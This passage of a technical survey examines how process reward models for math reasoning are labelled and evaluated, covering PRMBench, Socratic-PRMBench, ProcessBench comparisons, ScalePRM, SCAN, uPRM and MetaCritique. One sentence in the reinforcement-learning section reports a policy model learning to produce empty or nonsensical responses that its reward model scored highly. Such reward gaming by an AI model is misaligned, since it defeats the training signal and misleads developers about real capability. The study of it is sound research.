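| o1-mini (394 items only) | 68.8 | 86.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 95.5% | 21.2% |
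| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 51.5% | 61.1% |

Most of these labellers accept too many wrong steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepts 95.0% of the correct steps but catches only 13.0% of the wrong ones, much like the weaker models on Hard2Verify. The Math-Shepherd PRM is too strict, rejecting almost half of the correct steps.

Three volunteers, each with at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent, labelled 450 items and scored 83.8. Each volunteer was responsible for three categories, so the score for any one category seems to rest on one person. If the volunteers flagged about as many steps as the reference labels do, a score of 83.8 means that they found about 73% of the steps marked as wrong. They may have overlooked the other errors or been right to reject those labels, so the human score is not a reliable upper limit for models.

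The category averages can also mislead. Song and colleagues group the missing-condition, deception and multi-solution categories under "sensitivity", where the large Qwen PRM averages 77.0, its best result for any group. That average includes a 99.4 on the multi-solution items, where every step is correct and a model does well by approving them all. Without those items, its sensitivity average is 65.8, lower than its 73.9 on the four "soundness" categories (false statements, contradictions, misapplied rules and overconfident errors).

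Skywork's PRM with 7 billion parameters has two scores in the same paper, 65.1 in the main results and 36.2 in the analysis of bias. Neither looks like a misprint, because each fits the accuracies reported with it. At 65.1, the PRM accepts 88.5% of correct steps and catches 42.7% of wrong ones. At 36.2, it accepts 30.1% of correct steps and catches 79.7% of wrong ones. The paper seems to combine two evaluation runs, because the PRM's detailed scores in the appendix match the main results for four types of error and are far lower for the other four, where it flags most steps as wrong. The most likely reason is a change in the threshold for accepting a step, since that would shift the two accuracies in opposite directions and Skywork's scores have no natural cutoff. If so, the 29-point difference is little evidence of how well the PRM distinguishes right steps from wrong ones.

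*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) reports later scores for small PRMs. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter PRMs on the same 80,000 solutions but with different labels. Ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave a PRMScore of 38.8. Labels that also reward an increase in the success rate from one step to the next gave 49.6. The researchers' own labels, based on how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones, gave 58.8, or 60.7 when combined with some Monte Carlo labels.

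The score of 38.8 is lower than a coin toss would get. A PRM that ranks steps better than chance can score this low only if it flags more than half of them, so its threshold is probably poorly suited to PRMBench. Lee and colleagues also report AUC, which measures how well scores separate two classes without using a threshold. Monte Carlo labels and the new labels give almost the same AUC, 0.759 and 0.765. Much of the 20-point gap in PRMScore may therefore come from where the scores fall relative to the threshold. Neither these small PRMs nor the early-2025 results show how well a 2026 frontier model would do.

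### How reliable the inserted labels are

Five volunteers checked only 10% of the items, about 620, and decided whether each change was plausible, wrong in the intended way, and different from the original. They judged over 92% of the changes correct and over 98% different. The 92% figure has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points and suggests that around 500 of the 6,216 items may be defective. The volunteers assessed each change as a whole, so their judgments don't measure the error rate of the step labels.

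That matters because GPT-4o can introduce an error as intended and still list the wrong steps. One printed item asks for the product of (1 + cos(kπ/8)) for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is 1/8. GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, and steps 8 to 15 count as wrong. But step 9 gives the formula correctly, steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, step 14 rightly notes that it doesn't help, and step 15 has the right answer. The first false claim is in step 12, which turns an expression worth about 1.31 into √2, or about 1.41. GPT-4o as a labeller flagged all eight steps and matched 15 of the 16 labels in the item. Gemini-2.0-thinking matched ten, and three of its "mistakes" were accepting the true statements in steps 9, 11 and 14. (It also accepted the false step 12.)

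The same item ends with a remark that "the mistake" did not change the answer. In another, the altered step starts "Incorrectly substitute". A solver who believed the step would not write that, and a labeller could flag it without checking any algebra. Wording may also help labellers find overconfident errors. GPT-4o tends to put these near the end, with the first wrong step on average at step 11.4 of 14.2. In the printed example, the solution has already reached $1,250 when an added step, worded as a closer look, gives 12,500. The large Qwen PRM catches more of these errors than of any other type. A researcher could test for such clues by hiding the problem and the earlier steps and counting the errors the labeller still finds.

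Other inserted errors may be harder to find than natural ones, because GPT-4o wrote them to look plausible. The missing conditions in PRMBench are hard for both labellers in the first table. Natural and inserted errors may also measure different things, since o1-mini scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o on ProcessBench, but the gap was only two points on PRMBench. These scores don't show which kind of error is harder, because the measures and labelling rules differ and o1-mini labelled only a small sample of PRMBench. GPT-4o might also recognise its own alterations, although it scored below Gemini.

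Song and colleagues took source solutions from both the training and the test part of PRM800K. Training a PRM on that dataset may therefore expose it to the original steps, labeled as correct, and the PRM could then flag an altered step because it differs from the original. The results show no large benefit from this overlap. Llemma-PRM800k-7B scored only 52.0, while a PRM from the same family trained on other data scored 50.5. A stronger PRM might memorize more, so excluding the source solutions from training is still safer.

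### Socratic-PRMBench

Li and colleagues built Socratic-PRMBench to test whether labellers find errors equally well in different kinds of reasoning. It divides steps into six kinds, such as restating the problem, breaking it into parts, deducing a conclusion and checking earlier work. It contains 2,995 flawed solutions and covers 20 types of error.

Its source solutions depend on models at more stages than PRMBench's do. GPT-4o first rewrote 19,000 existing solutions into the six-part format. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the results and used it to solve new problems. They kept a solution only if its final answer was right and GPT-4o approved every step, so a mistake that GPT-4o overlooked could remain in a "correct" source. GPT-4o then inserted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each was plausible and of the intended type, accepting 92.7% of the items.

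Three volunteers repeated this check on a tenth of the items and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Gemini can replace human reviewers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Gemini accepted 92.7% of the items. If the volunteers accepted the same share, chance agreement would be about 86% and kappa only about 0.5. If they saw only items that Gemini had already accepted, then they rejected 6.7% of their sample of the finished benchmark.

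The best labeller in 2025 was OpenAI's o3-mini, with a PRMScore of 75.7, and the best PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with 68.0. Li and colleagues suggest that this PRM does better than Math-Shepherd's because it was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. But the model came from Zhang and colleagues' work on consensus filtering, so its result can't be credited to human labels alone.

Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable, because about a third of the steps in Socratic-PRMBench are wrong. GPT-4o performs almost identically on both at the level of steps:

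| | Wrong steps in the benchmark | Correct steps accepted by GPT-4o | Wrong steps caught by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | About 16% | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
| Socratic-PRMBench | About 33% | 83.0% | 57.5% | 70.8 |

The higher score comes from the larger share of wrong steps. When wrong steps are more common, the same false-alarm rate lowers precision on them less, which raises negative F1.

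Bias toward accepting or rejecting steps is also a problem in this benchmark, as is redundancy. The Qwen PRM accepts 90.8% of correct steps but catches only 42.9% of wrong ones. Skywork's PRM catches 93.0% of wrong steps but accepts only 22.7% of correct ones. The threshold may again explain Skywork's result, because Li and colleagues evaluated PRMs with the PRMBench software and the result resembles the stricter of the two Skywork runs in the PRMBench paper. When the task is to combine earlier conclusions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 96.9 on unsound final conclusions but 56.9 on redundant ones.

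Almost all labellers do worse on errors in restating problems, breaking them into parts and gathering information than on errors in deduction, combining results and checking. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few examples of the first three. The position of the errors may also contribute, since errors in restating a problem first appear at step 1.5 on average, compared with step 7.2 for errors in combining results. Li and colleagues also found that the Qwen PRM and o3-mini tend to report errors too late. Separating the two explanations would require inserting the same type of error at different positions.

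### Labels fixed by formal rules

Pisano and Navigli's dataset consists of planning problems, each with a starting state, a goal and actions with exact preconditions. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a move is legal only if the disk is on top of its pile and doesn't land on a smaller one. No person or language model decides whether a step is good. The dataset is training data, but the researchers hold back a tenth of it, and one whole type of problem, for testing.

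A program starts at the initial state, draws several actions at random, including illegal ones, and labels each. It then takes the first action of an optimal plan, found with an algorithm that guarantees a shortest plan, and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the goal. The program turns each action into a sentence and gives it one of five scores.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
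| Illegal in the current state | 0 |
| Legal, but the goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Legal, but the best plan must return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any optimal plan | 0.75 |
| Part of an optimal plan | 1 |

There are 14,714 problems of eleven types, with 984,974 labelled steps. The planner determines whether the goal is still reachable, which Monte Carlo labels can only estimate from how often a particular completer succeeds. The program always continues from an optimal action, so it never has to label steps that follow an error.

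The rules make the category of each action certain, but the scores are a choice. For example, the rules of the Tower of Hanoi don't imply that a wasted move deserves 0.5. The scores also combine validity with progress, so a legal detour loses points for the same reason as the repeated division in the gelato problem. A PRM trained to detect only false steps would therefore disagree with some of these labels without making a mistake.

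Inserted errors whose labels are certain are considerably less realistic. The wrong actions in the planning data are chosen at random, whereas a model's mistakes usually have a cause, such as a misread condition or a half-remembered theorem. The problems are also small, with optimal plans averaging about eight actions, partly because Pisano and Navigli excluded very long ones. Errors inserted by GPT-4o are closer to ordinary mathematics, but they depend on the kinds of mistakes GPT-4o generates, and their labels are less certain.

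In all three datasets, the researchers largely determined how often each type of error occurs. Such data can show that a labeller often fails to notice a missing condition. GPT-4o, for example, scored 34.7% on conditions it had removed itself. Estimating how many errors the labeller would miss in a developer's training data also requires knowing how often the solutions there omit a condition and whether those omissions are equally hard to spot.

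## Judging labels by the reward model trained on them

Human audits are slow, so developers often judge generated labels indirectly. They train a process reward model on the labels, run it on ProcessBench and treat a higher F1 as evidence of better labels, which requires no new human labels. But the score also depends on the training problems, which solutions are labelled and how many, the base model, and the threshold that turns step scores into verdicts. Ranking labelling methods fairly requires holding all of these constant, and even then the score doesn't measure how many labels are correct.

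### The Qwen comparison of label sources

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, ran such a comparison in January 2025. They trained four PRMs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives each PRM's F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
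| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Only the comparison between the two PRMs trained on the Qwen team's data is controlled, because both were trained on the same problems and solutions. One used labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and the other used labels from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models as completers. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher, which is more than sampling error alone would explain (about three points either way for this difference). Each PRM has only one score, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

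The average doesn't show that the ranking reversed between easy and hard problems. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 13 points higher than the one trained on judge labels on grade-school problems, but much lower on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on judge labels. This fits the tendency of completers to fail on hard problems even after correct steps.

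The Monte Carlo labels may still be accurate by their own standard, which is whether the completer can reach the correct answer from a given step. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first incorrect step. A PRM that perfectly predicted the completer's success would still give low scores to correct steps in hard problems, and so would do badly on ProcessBench. The 6.4 points therefore reflect both errors in the labels and a difference in what the labels mean.

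The comparison with human labels changes the problems and solutions as well as the labeller. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and a different model wrote its solutions. The quantities are also hard to compare, because PRM800K contains only 75,000 solutions, so its 264,000 "samples" can't all be separate solutions. The PRM trained on human labels still scored highest on olympiad problems, which is impressive because it hadn't seen any in its PRM training. Careful labels are a plausible reason, but this design can't separate their effect from that of the solutions.

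Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain from 28.9 to 40.1 between the two Monte Carlo sets to the larger amount of data. But the problems, solutions and completers also changed, and another of their results counts against this explanation. In preliminary work, they trained a PRM on Monte Carlo labels for at least three million solutions, six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems. It averaged 40.2, almost the same as with 860,000 solutions.

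### Filtering, soft labels and thresholds

Consensus filtering discarded solutions with conflicting labels, leaving about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these did about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels and clearly outperformed the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

The same filter had a much larger effect on a bigger collection. Zhang and colleagues applied it to three million samples and kept half. The 7B PRM they eventually released had an average F1 of 73.5, and Ding and colleagues list 1.5 million training samples for it, which matches the size of the filtered set. Filtering seems to have raised F1 by about 33 points on the large collection but only about six on the small one. The larger set had more problems and included solutions by newer models, and its higher rate of agreement suggests that its labels may also have been better. The published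 results don't show how much each difference contributed. Knowing only that a developer used consensus filtering, one could expect the PRM to score anywhere from the mid-40s to the mid-70s.

Filtering also changed how hard labels compared with soft labels (the fraction of continuations that succeed). Before filtering, PRMs trained on either kind had the same average F1, 40.2. After filtering, PRMs trained on hard labels did much better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label of 3/8 on a correct step blurs the distinction a PRM should learn. They also argue that eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the fraction.

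The filter probably also favours hard labels. It keeps only solutions where the judge's error location matches the first step at which no continuation succeeded, so the hard labels in every remaining solution agree with the judge on that location. The soft labels on the accepted steps can still be anything from 1/8 to 1.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the success rate that a step needed to count as correct, from 1/8 to 7/8. The PRM got worse as they raised it, so they recommend the lowest threshold. This helps with training, but it doesn't identify the threshold with the most accurate labels. A stricter threshold labels fewer wrong steps as correct but more correct steps as wrong, and the experiment shows which mixture of these errors did less harm to this PRM. A stricter threshold also shortens the training solutions, because the steps after the first "incorrect" label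 are dropped.

### Trained models that score below or above their labeller

A PRM's score doesn't reliably measure the accuracy of its labels, because it often differs widely from the labeller's own score on the same benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, nearly 15 points above the PRM trained on its labels and 12 points below the one trained on the larger filtered set.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that produces step labels without human annotators or known answers, by having a verifier model check each solution several times. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, verified them and served as the base model for the PRM.

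| Labeller | Labeller's own F1 | Training labels | Trained PRM's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | Its labels on 860,000 samples | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | Its labels on about 1.5 million samples, where they matched Monte Carlo labels | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | One verification per solution | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | Majority of 16 verifications for each step | 65.1 |

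A small part of the 15-point gap comes from how researchers test the labeller. The score of 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comes from a majority vote over eight runs, and Zhang and colleagues describe no such vote for their training labels. Voting adds only about three points for this model.

The prompts differ as well. Zhang and colleagues asked the judge to analyse each paragraph, stop at the first error and conclude with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Rahman and colleagues included two worked examples and asked for a verdict on every step, whereas ProcessBench requires only the index of the earliest wrong step. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct may therefore label more accurately under Rahman and colleagues' prompt than it did when it scored 52.2.

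#### Why a PRM can be worse than its labeller

The judge in the Qwen comparison has ten times as many parameters as the PRM and writes out an analysis before its verdict, while the PRM scores a step without writing anything. The PRM was also trained on solutions by one family of models, but ProcessBench includes solutions by Llama models as well. Even perfect labels wouldn't remove these disadvantages.

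The size of the trained model alone noticeably affects its score. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM with 72 billion parameters using the same procedure, and it scored 78.3, almost five points more than the smaller version. A developer who compared those two scores without knowing the model sizes might wrongly conclude that the larger PRM was trained on better labels.

#### Why it can be better

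Suppose a labeller makes random mistakes on 20% of steps, regardless of their content. A PRM trained on enough similar steps learns how often the labeller marks them correct, so it will score correct steps at about 0.8 and wrong steps at about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it then classifies all of them correctly despite the labeller's mistakes.

Suppose another labeller is right on 90% of steps but always accepts one kind of error, such as a missing condition. The PRM learns to accept that error too, and training on more of this labeller's data doesn't help.

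| Labeller | Label accuracy | Accuracy of an ideal PRM trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes on 20% of steps | 80% | 100% |
| Always accepts an error found in 10% of steps | 90% | 90% |

In this example, the less accurate labels produce the better PRM, so even a perfectly controlled comparison can rank the less accurate labels higher. Unlike an ideal PRM, a real one can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. Ding and colleagues found that a PRM trained on uncorrected Monte Carlo labels quickly overfitted to the noise.

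Monte Carlo labels are an intermediate case. As calculated earlier, hard estimation labels a wrong step correct 83% of the time if 20% of continuations recover from it. A PRM that learned this frequency would score the step at 0.83 and accept it at the usual threshold of 0.5. But if correct steps of the same difficulty score close to 1, a higher threshold would separate them from the wrong step. The same labels could then give a poor or a good ProcessBench result depending on the threshold, which is not part of the labelling.

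Filtering can produce even larger improvements over the labeller. Suppose that two labellers each locate the error correctly in 70% of solutions, independently of each other, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong location one time in five. Both are right on 49% of solutions, and both make the same mistake on 1.8%. Keeping only the solutions on which they agree leaves 50.8% of the data, and over 96% of those labels are correct, compared with 70% for either labeller alone.

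In practice, the two labellers share more mistakes than this because some solutions are hard for both. Filtering also leaves out many of the hardest solutions, so the PRM has to generalise to them. Still, the arithmetic makes it less surprising that a PRM trained on filtered labels can outperform the judge. The filtered data also contain information the judge was not given, because Monte Carlo labelling uses the known answer to each problem.

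Neither filtering nor known answers can explain the increase from 52.2 to 61.8 in *ScalePRM*. The PRM learned from single verifications by its own base model, and the researchers kept nearly all of them. The increase may come from averaging over random mistakes or from the difference in prompts. Training may also have taught the model to use knowledge that it doesn't apply reliably when prompted.

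### ScalePRM: an audit alongside the benchmark score

For their main experiments, Rahman and colleagues used a stronger verifier, Qwen3-32B, on 64,000 solutions to 8,000 problems. They compared a single verification with several methods that used more computation. The best method was to run 16 verifications, take a majority vote on each step, and train on one verification that matched the vote on every step. They also tested whether the verifier needed the known answer by providing it in a separate condition.

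| Labels | F1 of PRM giving verdicts only | F1 of PRM explaining each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Verification revised after self-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verifier given the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

In this case the researchers also measured label accuracy. They annotated 75 solutions with 788 steps themselves, without seeing the generated labels. The labels from step-level voting matched their annotations on 89% of steps, and those from single verifications matched on 76%. If each solution counts as one observation, the margins of error are about seven and ten percentage points. These figures don't measure recall on wrong steps, and there is no measure of agreement between the annotators.

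In the audit, voting cut the labels' disagreement with the annotators from 24% to 11% of steps, which supports the claim that voting improved the labels. But it raised F1 by only 3.6 points for the PRM that gives verdicts only. We would expect a small gain if voting mainly removes mistakes that vary from run to run, since training can average out many of those anyway.

Changing the PRM's output format had a slightly larger effect. When trained on labels from single verifications, the PRM that explains its verdicts scored 59.8, while the one that doesn't scored 63.9. Someone who saw only these scores could easily mistake the 4.1-point gap for a difference in label quality.

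The researchers attribute the lower result with known answers to the verifier's relying too heavily on the final answer, accepting flawed steps when it was right and rejecting sound steps when it was wrong. This is plausible, but they report no audit of those labels, so they inferred label quality in this condition from the PRM's performance. For the PRM that gives only verdicts, the difference is also small, at 1.1 points, while each score has a sampling margin of nearly two points. The other PRM's scores differ by 2.5 points in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

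### SCAN: denoised Monte Carlo labels

Ding and colleagues tried to improve Monte Carlo labels without a judge. Their method, SCAN, first estimates how often the completer solves each problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. It keeps only problems that the completer usually solves, and uses Monte Carlo to label steps only in solutions with wrong final answers. It labels every step correct in solutions with right final answers. This saves computation but adds flawed solutions with correct answers to the training data, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

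SCAN then softens the labels near the predicted error, because Monte Carlo estimation often places the error a step or two late. Within two steps of that location, the label is the step's success rate divided by the completer's self-confidence, capped at 1. If three of eight continuations succeed on a problem that the completer solves 75% of the time, the label is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. The division is meant to make labels from strong and weak completers comparable. Earlier steps still get hard labels.

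A PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench, and one trained on 197,000 samples from three completers averaged 59.1. Ding and colleagues infer from their best-of-N results that even the small completer can produce data comparable in quality to human annotation. The ProcessBench results seem to support this, since a PRM trained on the human-annotated PRM800K averaged 56.5.

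The two parts of F1 don't support that conclusion. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the small completer's labels located 41.6% of the errors but accepted only 52.7% of the sound solutions. Like the best *SCAN* PRM, it rejected far more sound solutions than the PRM trained on human labels.

Ding and colleagues had no human labels for their training data, so they measured noise on ProcessBench instead. Denoising reduced the noise rate from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, and from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These direct comparisons with human labels are good evidence that the method helps, although some of the reduction probably comes from leaving out problems that the completer finds hard.

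These noise rates are less informative about the actual training set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled none of it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct labelled only 26,000 of the 197,000 samples. The 1.5-billion-parameter completer, which has no corresponding noise rate, labelled about half. The accuracy of most of the training labels must therefore be inferred from other completers and from the PRM's score.

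Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct produced only a small share of the data, and the other two completers produced most of it, which also weakens a claim about self-improvement. The model scores 19.9 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge, and Ding and colleagues describe the rise to 59.1 as the result of training on its own data. The 19.9 is the wrong baseline for a Monte Carlo labeller, which solves problems and compares the results with known answers instead of looking for errors.

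A better test of the denoising combines it with consensus filtering. Ding and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge and trained each PRM on 100,000 samples. The PRM averaged 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with SCAN labels. Because the number of samples and the judge were the same, the 8.3-point gain can more reliably be credited to SCAN, although part of it comes from SCAN's selection of easier problems.

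### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes uPRM, a method that uses neither human labels nor known answers. It starts with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a set of solutions. For each possible location of the first error, the researchers put a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that location. They treat the location as plausible if the model assigns these signs a high probability.

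The method scores about 13 solutions in one long prompt, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The PRM, which has the same base model, then learns by reinforcement learning to choose locations with a high joint score. A high score doesn't guarantee accurate locations. It could become misleadingly high when all solutions in a batch had the same kind of label, such as when all were marked error-free, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

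There are no fixed training labels to check, but the researchers compared predictions with the human labels in PRM800K, whose solutions they had used for training.

| | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model scoring each solution separately | 25% | 57% | 0.34 |
| Trained uPRM | 33% | 65% | 0.43 |

This measures the base model's separate judgments and the finished PRM, but not the joint scores that trained the PRM. The accuracy of those scores is still only inferred from the improvement. With an F1 of 0.43, the PRM also disagrees with people about most of the flawed solutions it learned from.

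On ProcessBench, uPRM averages 48.4 over the four sets, a large gain of 11 points over the 37.2 from the base model's separate scoring. That baseline is weak because the model must output a plus or minus sign immediately, without reasoning first. The same base model scores 52.2 when it can write a critique, according to the results Rahman and colleagues list. uPRM therefore outperforms the base model as a "judge" only under the weaker of these two prompts.

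### Reinforcement learning as a further test

Some researchers use the PRM to reward a language model during training, which makes the result even harder to trace back to the labels. In *ScalePRM*, a PRM that explains its verdicts scored lower on ProcessBench than one that doesn't (65.7 against 67.5), although both learned from the same step-level votes. Yet the language model trained with the explaining PRM as its reward was more accurate, averaging 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the other. Both rewards used only the PRM's final verdict on the solution, so the step verdicts mattered only through their influence on that verdict.

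The uPRM experiments included a PRM trained on human labels for the same PRM800K solutions. When the researchers used it alone to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the PRM trained without labels, training lasted for the entire run. When they used the human-labelled PRM with another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model learned to produce empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. Human labels on ordinary solutions don't train a PRM to score empty ones, so this kind of failure provides little evidence about whether the labels were accurate.

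## Checking whether written critiques are right

ProcessBench compares only the step number at the end of a critique with the human label, so a critique that names the right step for a false reason gets full credit. This matters if a person will rely on the critique, or if a model will learn from it or use it to revise the solution, but not if a developer wants only the label.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

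Step 2 of math-22, the cosine problem, contains a correct claim, that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the wrong formula for it, cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Reflecting θ about 180° gives 360° − θ, so the identity should be cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives cos 208° = cos 152° and the right answer.

The QwQ-32B-Preview critique that Zheng and colleagues print rightly rejects this formula. But it also claims that cos θ = cos(360° − θ) expresses a symmetry about 360°, and that symmetry about 180° isn't directly related to cosine being an even function. This identity is the symmetry about 180°, and it follows from evenness and the 360° period. It also repairs the step, but QwQ didn't use it to do so.

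A worse critique could get the same credit, such as "Step 2 is the first error, because 180° − 208° is 28°, not −28°." The location is right but the reason is false, since the solution's subtraction was correct. Making the suggested change would give cos 208° = cos 28° and the same wrong answer as before, n = 28. The critique could also add that step 3 is wrong because cosine is an odd function. ProcessBench would not penalise this invented fault, because it scores only the location of the first error.

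*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) estimates how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques in a related task, where generative reward models write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those made by a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with a human one, so these figures include critiques that named a real fault the human had not mentioned.

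Wang and colleagues found almost no such mismatch in mathematics, where a right final answer rarely came with an invalid solution. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, because a model choosing between two responses can easily be right by luck. This result is hard to reconcile with ProcessBench, in which people found a wrong step in 18.8% of the MATH solutions with right answers. The ProcessBench solutions came from older models, and Wang and colleagues had Gemini compare each solution with a reference instead of asking experts to check every step.

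Their argument about luck still applies to step feedback. Suppose a labeller understands 60% of the items and guesses on the rest. If it has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", lucky guesses make up 25% of its right verdicts. If it has to locate an error in a ten-step solution or say that there is none, it has eleven options, and lucky guesses make up less than 6%. The real share for locations is probably higher, because errors in ProcessBench cluster in the early steps and a labeller can improve its odds by guessing those.

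### MetaCritique: scoring a critique claim by claim

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, developed a method called MetaCritique to score the text itself. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the response. It then splits the reference critique and the critique under test into atomic claims, the smallest pieces of information that make sense on their own. Finally, it judges the claims one by one and explains each judgment. The scores are:

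- Precision, the share of the critique's claims that are true.
- Recall, the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique under test states or implies.
- F1, calculated from the two as before.

For math-22, a reference critique might make three claims: step 2 has the first error, cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and the identity needed is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The critique under test might make four claims.

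| Claim | True? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 has the first error | Yes | Yes |
| The identity in step 2 has the wrong sign | Yes | Yes |
| 180° − 208° is 28°, not −28° | No | No |
| Step 3 is wrong because cosine is an odd function | No | No |

Precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and recall is 2/3 = 0.67, so F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57.

Precision is easy to inflate because every claim counts equally. One reasonable way to split QwQ's critique of math-22 gives eight claims. Two are false, the one about symmetry and the remark that the identity for cos(180° + θ) doesn't directly apply, so precision is 0.75. But two of the true claims are only that steps 0 and 1 are correct, and without them precision falls to 0.67. A false main reason also lowers precision no more than a false aside. With a reasoning model like QwQ, the evaluator also has to decide whether a passing thought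 counts as a claim.

#### Agreement with people

Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 flawed answers from question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarisation. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models. Two postgraduate students judged the claims, and a third reviewed their work and settled disagreements. GPT-4 matched the resulting labels on 88% to 89% of judgments about truth and 85% to 87% of judgments about coverage. Another postgraduate did about as well on a sample of 100 claims. When GPT-4 judged truth without first writing a reference answer, its accuracy on the model-written critiques fell from 88.0% to 81.5%.

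The F1 scores based on GPT-4's judgments correlated with those based on the students' judgments at 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

These results cover only the last stage of the method. The students judged the same claims against the same GPT-4 references, so a fault that GPT-4 left out of a reference was missing from both sets of scores. The comparison also puts the simple rating at a disadvantage, because the human scores used as the target were calculated with MetaCritique's formula. People separately rated the reference critiques 6.56 out of 7 on average, but a general rating doesn't show how many faults the references missed.

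Scoring against the references also seems to favour long critiques. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, human-written critiques had the highest precision, 83.2%, but their average F1 was only 64.0, below GPT-3.5 (68.7) and the critique model Auto-J (71.1). The human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references. The people may have missed real faults or left out points that weren't worth making, and either would lower recall in the same way.

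### True faults that the reference omits

Suppose the last claim in the example is instead that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so the solution's result can't be right. This claim is true but isn't in the reference. MetaCritique scores truth separately from coverage, so precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.71. A method that only counts matches with the reference would score the claim as if it were false, leaving precision at 0.50 and F1 at 0.57.

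Wang and colleagues use the second kind of method to train generative reward models. Their references are human critiques from HelpSteer3, a dataset of paired responses. A language model extracts the core points from the human critique and the generated one, then calculates F1 from the overlap. The reward model gets a bonus if it chose the better response and its critique has an F1 above 0.5.

If the reference lists a share c of the true faults, a critique that lists every true fault has a precision of c, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2c/(1 + c). When the reference lists two of three faults, the complete critique scores 0.8, while a critique that misses the same fault as the reference scores 1. Wang and colleagues' threshold reduces this problem, because the complete critique earns the bonus as long as the reference lists more than a third of the faults. But if the human reference lists one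 fault and the model finds only a different one, the overlap is zero and a correct critique counts as flawed.

Human references still greatly help the model that checks the critiques. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 generated critiques by hand as right or wrong, then tested two ways of predicting those labels.

| Model doing the check | Asked directly whether the critique is right | Compares core points with a human critique |
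|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 (49%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
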